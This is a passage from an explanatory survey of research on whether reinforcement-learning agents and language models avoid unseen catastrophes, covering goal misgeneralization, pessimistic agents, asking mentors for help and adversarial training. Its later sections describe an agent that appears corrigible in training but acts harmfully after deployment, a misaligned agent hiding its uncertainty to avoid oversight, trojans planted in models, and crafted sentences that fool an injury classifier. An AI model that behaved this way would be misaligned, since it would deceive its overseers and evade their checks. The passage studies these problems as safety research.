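The same remedies helped little in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. The agent earned 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for falling into lava or running out of time. They used four training sets, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. For each set, they trained five agents separately and combined them either by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences.

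Neither combination significantly reduced catastrophes in new levels compared with a single agent, although there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Good performance on a small set of training levels again did not lead to good performance elsewhere.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between action and harm explains the difference. In the gridworld, the agent dies immediately after the wrong move. In CoinRun, it lands in the lava about five steps after it jumps, and it can't change where it lands once it is in the air. The network therefore needs to recognise that a jump from a given spot at a given speed will end in lava, which is harder than recognising lava on the next square. A blocker that recognises only the last step before the harm would act too late to prevent it.

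OATML offers another possible reason. Five agents may each have a sensible plan for getting past a pool of lava, but combining their choices at every step can produce a sequence of actions that none of them planned. This matters less in the gridworld, because the agent has no momentum. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

The ensemble was still useful for predicting catastrophes. Each of the five agents estimated its future reward, and Kenton and colleagues combined the estimates into a warning score:

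*U* = α*μ* + β*σ*

Here *μ* is the agents' average estimate and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree. *α* and *β* are the weights on each (this *α* is unrelated to the step size). If the score crosses a threshold, the agent can call for human help. In tests on 1,000 new levels, including *σ* in the score improved predictions of whether a catastrophe would occur on the next step when the agents had trained on 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on more levels, or for predictions up to ten steps ahead.

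A warning one step before landing has limited value as a safety measure, because the agent is already in the air and can't save itself. The warning prevents the catastrophe only if the human can intervene in a way the agent can't. Earlier warnings would be more useful but were harder to get right.

### Avoiding obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal

The agents in the moved-lava test became visibly incompetent. An agent can also stay competent in a new place but use its skills for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralization.

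The researchers used a fuller version of CoinRun, with enemies and obstacles. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else changed the score. The agent learned to avoid obstacles without an explicit penalty, because dying meant missing the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

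Training had varied the obstacles but kept the coin in the same place, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. Going right was apparently easier to learn. The training method, PPO, trains one part of the agent to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. In a further test, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although its reward estimate was highest just before the wall.

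Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. The first is that the agent pursues some reward, and the second is that it follows a rule without having a goal. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but the first explanation fits its behaviour better on average. In a small gridworld, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when it got stuck.

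A penalty could go wrong in the same way. For example, a coding agent might learn only to leave alone files whose names begin with "test". If lava in training was always at the bottom of a pit, an agent might learn to avoid pits, and would then run into lava on level ground.

Occasionally breaking the coincidence in training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in new ones. Small variations worked less well in a different game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was somewhere in a region in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. The comparison is only suggestive because the games differ, but agents may learn more from a few very different examples than from many slightly different ones.

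Ordinary training may not correct a mistake that only rare examples reveal, because an agent that is wrong in one environment out of 10,000 loses almost no reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that instead minimises the agent's largest expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. A rare environment where the agent does badly then counts as much as a common one.

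The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret cannot. In gridworld experiments, agents trained in randomly varied environments still learned the wrong goal, and methods that selected environments by regret did better. But these methods didn't always find the policy that the theory requires, and they can only select environments that the designers' generator can produce.

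### What a guarantee for new environments covers

Developers can sometimes put a reliable limit on failures in environments the agent has never seen. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with probabilistic safety guarantees for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments.

A simple guarantee of this kind shows why that condition matters. The developers finish training, draw *m* fresh environments from the same source, and record the share in which the agent causes a catastrophe. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true rate is at most

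observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*m*)

If 20 out of 1,000 test environments end in catastrophe, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5.9%. This bound holds regardless of how the agent works or what its network has learned, provided the test environments are a fair sample of those the agent will meet later.

Suppose an agent always dies when a bridge is in an unusual position and never dies otherwise. If one environment in 1,000 has such a bridge, the catastrophe rate is 0.1%. At a new site where half the environments have one, the same agent's rate is 50%. The original guarantee was correct, but it applied to a different mix of environments.

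The catastrophe rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of environments. In the bridge example, the distance is 0.499, and the rate rises by that amount. If developers knew the distance was 0.01, they could add one percentage point to their limit and keep the guarantee. But they seldom know the distance, because they would need to know what deployment looks like.

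In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the distance between the training and test environments is zero because both come from the same source. In the moved-lava test, it is 1, the maximum, because training never includes either of the altered layouts. A guarantee based on the training layout is therefore useless for the altered ones, no matter how many episodes support it.

### Has the picture changed since 2019?

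Recent evidence suggests that agents mostly don't avoid a familiar danger in an unfamiliar place. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safety algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. Such algorithms train an agent to pursue reward while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. One of them, PPO-Lag, raises its penalty during training when the agent exceeds the limit. Policies that respected the limits in training frequently broke them with unseen patients, who faced the same danger but whose bodies responded differently.

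A shield helped by using a learned model of how the patient would respond to filter out unsafe actions. Across three types of diabetes and three age groups, it increased the time that blood sugar spent in the target range by 13–14% for PPO-Lag and another strong algorithm, CPO. This kind of shield predicts consequences, so unlike a blocker that only recognises actions resembling past catastrophes, it could also catch harm that takes time to develop. However, its predictions must be accurate for the new patient, and the results come from a simulator.

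Agents can break safety limits when the limits change, even if the dangers stay the same. *CORMA* (2026) tests agents that receive several safety limits as instructions, in combinations slightly different from those in training. One simplified version of the system broke the limits in seven of nine tasks. The full system did better, but the test measured how well agents adjust to new limits, which is easier than recognising a danger in a new setting.

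Language models might seem better placed, because they have read about lava before they ever play the game. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and gave them to four models without any training on the task. The prompt listed the available moves but didn't explain the goal or the dangers. In the lava world, where the maximum is about 40 points, the models scored as follows:

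| Model | Average score in the lava world |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 |

A typical success earns about 40 points and a typical death loses about 55. On that basis, the best model reached the goal in roughly half its attempts and GPT-5-mini in about a fifth. In one failed attempt, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava and planned to go around it, but miscounted its position, concluded that it was under the gap, and moved up into the lava. Avoiding the lava required the model to track its own position as well as recognize the danger. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at reading the grid.

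Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the lava world. Before training, the models averaged between −52 and −60 points. All four learned the task, and their scores in separate validation episodes rose along with their training scores. But Çağatan and Zhao don't make clear whether the validation episodes used a layout that was absent from training. If they used the training layout, the models could have succeeded by memorising a route, as A2C and Rainbow may have done before the lava moved.

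## Can an agent avoid a kind of danger it has never met?

An agent can avoid a kind of danger it has never met, but something other than a penalty has to give it a reason to. It may be able to predict the harm. Designers can also build it to treat its stated reward as uncertain, plan for the worst case or ask a person for help. These approaches have some mathematical or experimental support, mostly in small or idealised settings, but all of them are less reliable when a new danger looks ordinary.

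### Predicting harm without causing it

A model-based agent can predict the result of an untried action by combining facts it learned separately, such as what a command does to a database table and what a company keeps in that table.

An agent that is unsure what an action will do can weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities. For example, an untried command might earn 5 points if it is harmless and lose 1,000 if it wipes a database. If the agent gives the wipe a 1% probability, the expected result is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5 points, so it doesn't run the command. At 0.1%, the expected result is about +4 points, so it does. The decision depends on the probability and the loss that the agent assigns to an outcome it has never observed.

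Reasoning alone can't supply those numbers. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. Without further assumptions, it can't tell which is which. In another example, a robot learns to make coffee on a surface that holds only mugs and ingredients, then encounters a surface with a vase on it. The robot may correctly predict that its arm will break the vase, but its training data are compatible with this being good, bad or neutral.

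An agent can best infer a new danger when the danger has familiar parts and leads to an outcome the agent already has a reason to avoid. Language models may have an advantage because their training text describes many dangers.

### Why an agent can't learn about every danger by exploring

An agent could try to fill the gaps in its knowledge by experimenting. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that thorough experimenting is fatal in a world with permanent traps. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually do about as well as anyone could from their current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

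The theorem assumes that the agent can't find a way to earn near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, if an agent meets the strong version of the standard, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses all real opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

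In the proof, an agent tries some course of action exactly *n* times and then gives it up. A second world is identical to the real one until the next try, which would earn the agent the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it gives up in both and misses the reward in the second. An agent that is optimal in every computable world can therefore never give up a course of action for good. But if each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue.

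One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

An agent can escape this result by not trying to be optimal everywhere. A Bayesian planner, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds and maximises expected reward, may decide that further exploration isn't worth it. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. The agent values each reward 10% less for every step of delay. At the first step, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets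 nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

This planner stops because of its initial probabilities, and with different ones it could have kept trying a fatal action. The theorem doesn't imply that every trained agent will meet disaster, since most have no guarantee of optimality in all environments. Developers can also let an agent explore in a simulator and restart it after each disaster, but it then learns only about the dangers the simulator includes.

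### Treating the stated reward as evidence

The coffee robot could predict what would happen to the vase but couldn't tell whether it mattered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by having the agent doubt its reward. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target, expecting the ground to be grass or dirt. Her reward favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

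Their agent treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. The true value is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses. The training environment has no lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, and any lava weight explains Alice's choice equally well. The agent learns that she dislikes grass but stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

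Doubt alone isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while a long route takes eight steps over dirt. The agent considers three equally likely values for crossing the lava:

| Value of crossing the lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
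| +20 | 26 | 2 |

The short route averages 6 points, so an agent that maximises the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent choose the route that does best under the worst plausible reward. Here, that is the long route. A coding agent could reason the same way about a live database. Its designers chose its reward for a sealed environment, so the reward carries no information about how bad losing a customer's data would be.

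In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it off the lava. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava indicator. The method still worked well when the stated reward used those numbers directly. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target, in which case the planner received it as a familiar type of terrain.

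Worst-case planning also makes the agent avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would steer around a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it could ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also needs at least one of its candidate rewards to be fairly close to the true reward. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no weighted sum of the three that expressed what Alice wanted.

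A worst-case planner has to judge how bad each route's result is by comparing it with a reference point, and the choice of reference can change its decision. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. Comparing routes with typical behaviour in training worked best in these experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

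### Planning for the worst possible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to the agent's whole model of the world. Their agent considers many world-models and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. (This β is unrelated to the β used for Alice's skill.) It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

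Such an agent would hardly explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose the next action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might get much more reward than the agent's own cautious plan would, and it always defers when every plan is worth zero in the worst case.

They prove a guarantee about any event *E* that has never happened. With probability at least

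1 − (1 − β) ÷ *w*

the agent never causes *E* for the first time. If *E* does happen, it is because the mentor took the action. Here *w* is the initial probability that the agent gave to a particular gloomy world, which matches the real one until *E* happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards.

As long as *E* hasn't happened, the gloomy world predicts everything the agent observes as well as the true world does, so observations can't make it less likely relative to the true world. If β is high enough, it therefore very probably stays among the models the agent considers. In the gloomy world, any plan that causes *E* immediately has zero value, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent what *E* is or that it would be bad.

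The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is one in a million and the designers want a 99% guarantee, 1 − β must be at most one in 100 million, so the agent must consider models that cover 99.999999% of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a while first can reduce the requirement, because the experience raises the probability of the true world and, with it, that of the gloomy one. But at any given β, the agent gets little protection from a catastrophe that it initially considered very unlikely.

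The mentor only has to avoid causing the catastrophe, whereas the person who blocked dangerous actions for Saunders and colleagues had to recognise danger in advance. The mentor's requirement is weaker, because a person might never stumble into a complicated disaster but still fail to notice an agent heading towards it. The mentor doesn't have to be very good at the task either. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more often.

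The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards stay above zero, and that the models have enough computing power to check whether *E* has happened. Nobody could run the agent with a set of models large enough to make the first assumption safe. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

A practical form of pessimism does not protect against first failures. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training pushes the estimate up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the recorded data, so that the network overestimates the danger. The agent then looks for an action with an estimate below a threshold. In simulated robot tasks, this cut the rate of catastrophic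 failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But the network learns what failure is from a signal the agent receives when it fails, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must fail a few times during training.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove a guarantee for an agent that doesn't hold probabilities over possible worlds. At each of *T* steps, the agent receives an input *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the action to take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities across all steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe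 and learns only from the mentor.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here π is the mentor's policy, and μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe. The left side is the difference in this probability, on the current input, between the mentor's action for that input and an action borrowed from what the mentor would do on another input. The right side is the distance between the two inputs multiplied by a constant, *L*. If the inputs are very similar, borrowing is therefore almost as safe as asking the mentor.

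Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero has regret approaching 1 in the worst case. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never does. Their construction divides the inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action separately in each, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others.

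Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. At least 9,000 sections have no question, so the agent has to guess in them and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows its current guess at the mentor's policy and asks occasional random questions to improve it. It also asks whenever the mentor has never demonstrated the planned action for a sufficiently similar input. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the other questions limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

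For two possible actions and inputs with *n* dimensions, the main theorem gives these upper limits, up to a constant factor:

expected regret: (*dL*/σ) × *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) × log *T*

expected questions: *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)) × ((*d*/σ) × log *T* + *D*^*n*)

Here *d* measures the complexity of the class of policies, and *D* is the largest distance between any two inputs. A smaller σ allows the inputs to be more concentrated in one area. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor a question approach zero, so the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor and eventually needs little help. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to more than two actions.

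The improvement can be very slow. Ignoring constants and other factors, the upper limit on how often an agent asks for help over a million steps is about 10% of steps with one-dimensional inputs and about 72% with ten-dimensional inputs. With ten dimensions, halving the main term in the regret limit takes about two million times as many steps. A real agent might do better than these limits, but real situations tend to have far more than ten dimensions.

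Plaut's agenda describes two later extensions. One covers environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. The guarantee there is weaker, because the average regret per step goes to zero but the total may keep growing. The other covers agents with no mentor, which can abstain by following a safe fallback that earns nothing. Within a certain distance of its training situations, such an agent acts unless it has learned that acting there does badly. Beyond that distance it always abstains, even where acting would have been fine. This distance is larger for agents that will run longer. The method works if situations arrive independently from one source and the rewards for acting change gradually, with no sudden cliff, as situations become less familiar.

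Plaut argues that agents should ask for supervision because people can't watch every action of every agent. He accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking, so he intends the approach as part of the training that makes agents cooperative, not as a way to catch uncooperative ones.

### When a new danger looks ordinary

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations needs to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a coding agent has often deleted old records from a test copy of a database, with the mentor's approval. It then encounters a live database with the same tables and almost the same settings. If the distance between the two situations is 0.01 and the same deletion is now certain to cause a catastrophe, local generalisation requires *L* to be at least 100, and the limit on regret rises in proportion to *L*. If the two databases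 look identical to the agent, the distance is zero and no value of *L* is large enough.

A better description of the situation could help. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray measuring 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, a suitable description would represent the two spots as very different. Similarly, a description that included whether a database was live would distinguish the live database from the copy. The agent needs only a reliable signal that the situation differs from those it knows, not the whole description. The proofs assume that the agent can measure this difference perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

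Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't use distances, but it has a similar limit. They define an event by what the agent has observed and done. If nothing in its observations distinguishes live data from a copy, deleting live data isn't a separate event under the theorem. It counts as deleting records from a database that looks like this one, which already has a precedent.

Plaut's group tested whether agents could detect a subtle change in CoinRun, in which the coin moves away from the end of the level. When an agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Plaut reports that several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. One of these methods relied on disagreement within an ensemble, which had been somewhat useful for predicting falls into lava in experiments by Kenton and colleagues. Plaut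 suspects that standard methods cope badly with a change as small as moving the coin.

Two simple rules did best, with moderate success. The agent asked for help either when its most probable action had a low probability, or with a fixed probability at every step, so that it was more likely to have asked the longer a level went on. Plaut notes that the second rule works because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might reach it before asking.

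Language models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Plaut describes a 2025 study in which his group gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The probabilities chat models gave their answers didn't match how often those answers were right, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct. This pattern was stronger in more capable models. The study tested only exam-style questions, though, and a model can be confident about how to carry out a command without recognising that the command is dangerous.

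In another 2025 experiment, which dealt more directly with danger, Plaut's group ran 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. More detailed instructions, which included quitting whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained 0.64 in safety on average.

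These results suggest that the models could recognise some risks but didn't reliably act on them without being told to. The experiment didn't test the safety reminder alone, without the option to quit, so part of the gain may have come from the reminder. The tasks also don't distinguish between recognising an unfamiliar situation and recognising a danger the model had read about, so it's unclear how the models would respond to a danger with no obvious warning signs.

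## Can rare failures be found and penalised before they happen?

Developers can find and penalise some rare failures before anyone relies on the agent. They search for situations in which it would fail, let it fail there in a test, and penalise it. A good search can find a failure thousands of times faster than random testing. There is much less evidence that penalising the failures it finds protects against the ones it misses.

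### A game between an agent and an adversary

Christiano (2019) describes the problem formally in *Learning with catastrophes*, an essay first posted in 2016. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. A single catastrophic transcript in the real world counts as complete failure. During training, the designers can ask an oracle, such as a quality analyst, whether a given transcript is catastrophic. Once the agent is acting in the real world, they have no time to ask.

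The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. With unlimited computing power, designers could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the agent caused no catastrophes. A competent learner would eventually reach that point, but the search is exponentially large.

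Christiano therefore replaces it with an adversary, a second learner that plays the environment. The agent and the adversary take turns, producing a transcript. If the oracle labels the transcript catastrophic, the agent gets −1 and the adversary gets +1. Otherwise the adversary gets −1. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. The hope is that if a skilled adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano thought this approach had serious problems and wouldn't work on its own.

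In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether agents need this training. He argued that a corrigible agent, roughly one that cooperates with human oversight and correction, would know enough to avoid catastrophes even if it wasn't very capable. Wei Dai replied that an agent could look corrigible throughout training and still do something harmful after deployment. On this view, developers need worst-case training to get a corrigible agent in the first place. Shah accepted the point. It seems right, because an agent learns to cooperate from a limited set of situations, just as it learns to avoid lava.

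Shah also noticed that the problem is solvable only if some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, no policy would qualify, because some environment would produce the terrible outcome however the agent acted. Christiano's oracle avoids this by counting a case as catastrophic only if the observations are plausible and the agent's decision is catastrophically bad. Shah pointed out that the training then covers only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen.

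### Using weaker agents to find failures

An adversary rewarded only when it makes an agent fail learns little until it succeeds, and a nearly safe agent rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After just under 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on as many random episodes as it had trained on would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no falls.

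They solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often. During training they recorded each starting position, which version of the agent was acting, and whether it failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the position and the version. To search for a failure, the program draws many starting positions at random, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the finished agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails.

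The predictor can be badly wrong about how often the finished agent fails and still be useful. Suppose an early version falls 20% of the time from an awkward position and 2% of the time from an easy one, and the finished agent is 10,000 times safer from both. The awkward position is still ten times as dangerous as the easy one. The search only requires a ranking of positions by risk, which the predictor can learn from the early version's failures.

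Uesato and colleagues tested the method on five humanoid agents and five agents driving a simulated car, where a failure was a collision with a wall. The table gives the median of the average number of episodes needed to find one failure.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in cost | 198 times | 3,100 times |

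For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster.

They also tried a simpler search that reran the agent from every position where it had failed during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent survived all of those positions and still fell from others.

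The predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails. The method, importance sampling, tests dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for doing so. Each failure counts as

(natural probability of the situation) ÷ (probability of testing it)

Suppose 1% of starting positions are awkward, but 500 of 1,000 tests use them. If the agent falls in 10 of those 500 tests and never from an easy position, each fall counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. For the humanoid, this approach needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed about 510,000.

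This method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise. The assumption can be false. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the Road Runner agent found a new way to die, and a predictor trained on its early deaths might well have directed the search to the wrong part of the screen.

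### Does correcting the failures found make a system safe?

Uesato and colleagues mostly measured how quickly they could find failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, also trained on the failures they found, a method called adversarial training. Their system had to add one sentence to a story without describing an injury. A language model wrote possible sentences, and a classifier blocked those that seemed to describe an injury. The researchers counted it as a catastrophe when the classifier let through a sentence that did describe one. They corrected the classifier with labelled examples instead of negative rewards, but the aim was the same.

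The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story extracts. Contractors then wrote injurious examples that it missed, and GPT-3 generated paraphrases of these. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

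Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure:

| Contractors' method | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The remaining failures also seemed milder. In small samples, the worst example that fooled the original classifier involved a lost hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

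On ordinary story extracts, though, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious extracts. With so few misses to begin with, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Both classifiers blocked any sentence they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This strict threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless extracts, but it barely affected the quality of the finished stories.

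A few months later, Daniel Ziegler assessed the project much less favourably in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that adversarial training hadn't reduced the random failure rate or eliminated highly egregious failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious and accepted it.

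Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' examples, which it could do without getting better at recognising injuries. Several features of the project would encourage this. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded low classifier scores and not severe injuries. Many found one trick and repeated it, and it kept working because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. The classifier was also too small to fit the new examples well.

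He therefore didn't regard the project as good evidence that adversarial training can't work. He proposed retraining far more often, concentrating on the worst failures, and using tasks in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. This classifier could fail because it didn't understand a sentence, but a system that needs skill to cause harm might only have to learn not to cause it.

The classifier is old, and even in 2022 a commenter found that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury when asked to go through the text step by step. But Nate Thomas, who co-authored the original study, replied that the sentence was written to fool a different model. The test of GPT-3 would be how easily someone with the same kind of tool could find sentences that fool it.

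### Training against failures without finding an example

Adversarial training needs an input that makes the model fail. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to do without one by disturbing the model's internal state. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the numbers passed from one layer to the next make up its latent state. If *f* is the part of the network before a chosen layer and *g* the part after it, the training procedure looks for parameters that minimise

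the largest value of loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is an ordinary input, *y* is the correct output, and the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The procedure finds the disturbance δ, within a small limit ε, that increases the loss most, then adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the correct output.

In the live-database example, the coding agent trains in a sealed environment where nothing indicates that a database is live. Its network might still have learned an internal representation of live databases from ordinary text. A disturbance could activate that representation during a routine task and expose the harmful behaviour without anyone having to build the situation. This works only if the network has such a representation and the disturbance reaches it. Some disturbances also produce internal states that no real input could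 cause.

To test the method, Casper and colleagues planted trojans, which are hidden responses to particular triggers, and then trained the models further on data without the triggers. In an image classifier, latent training gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on inputs. The improvement was 68% larger for both unfamiliar attacks and trojans triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% larger for trojans triggered by natural features. In a text classifier trained on Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, the advantage was about 1%.

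In the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, latent training removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset but worse with another, although the trojans were the same. With some settings, both methods made a trojan more entrenched. Training against known failures can also make unknown ones worse. Ordinary adversarial training left the image classifier more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks in most of the versions tested.

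Latent training is also hard to set up. The results depend heavily on which layer the designers disturb, and they have no principled way to choose the size of the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. This version may work better against those behaviours, but the designers have to name them first, which loses part of the original method's advantage.

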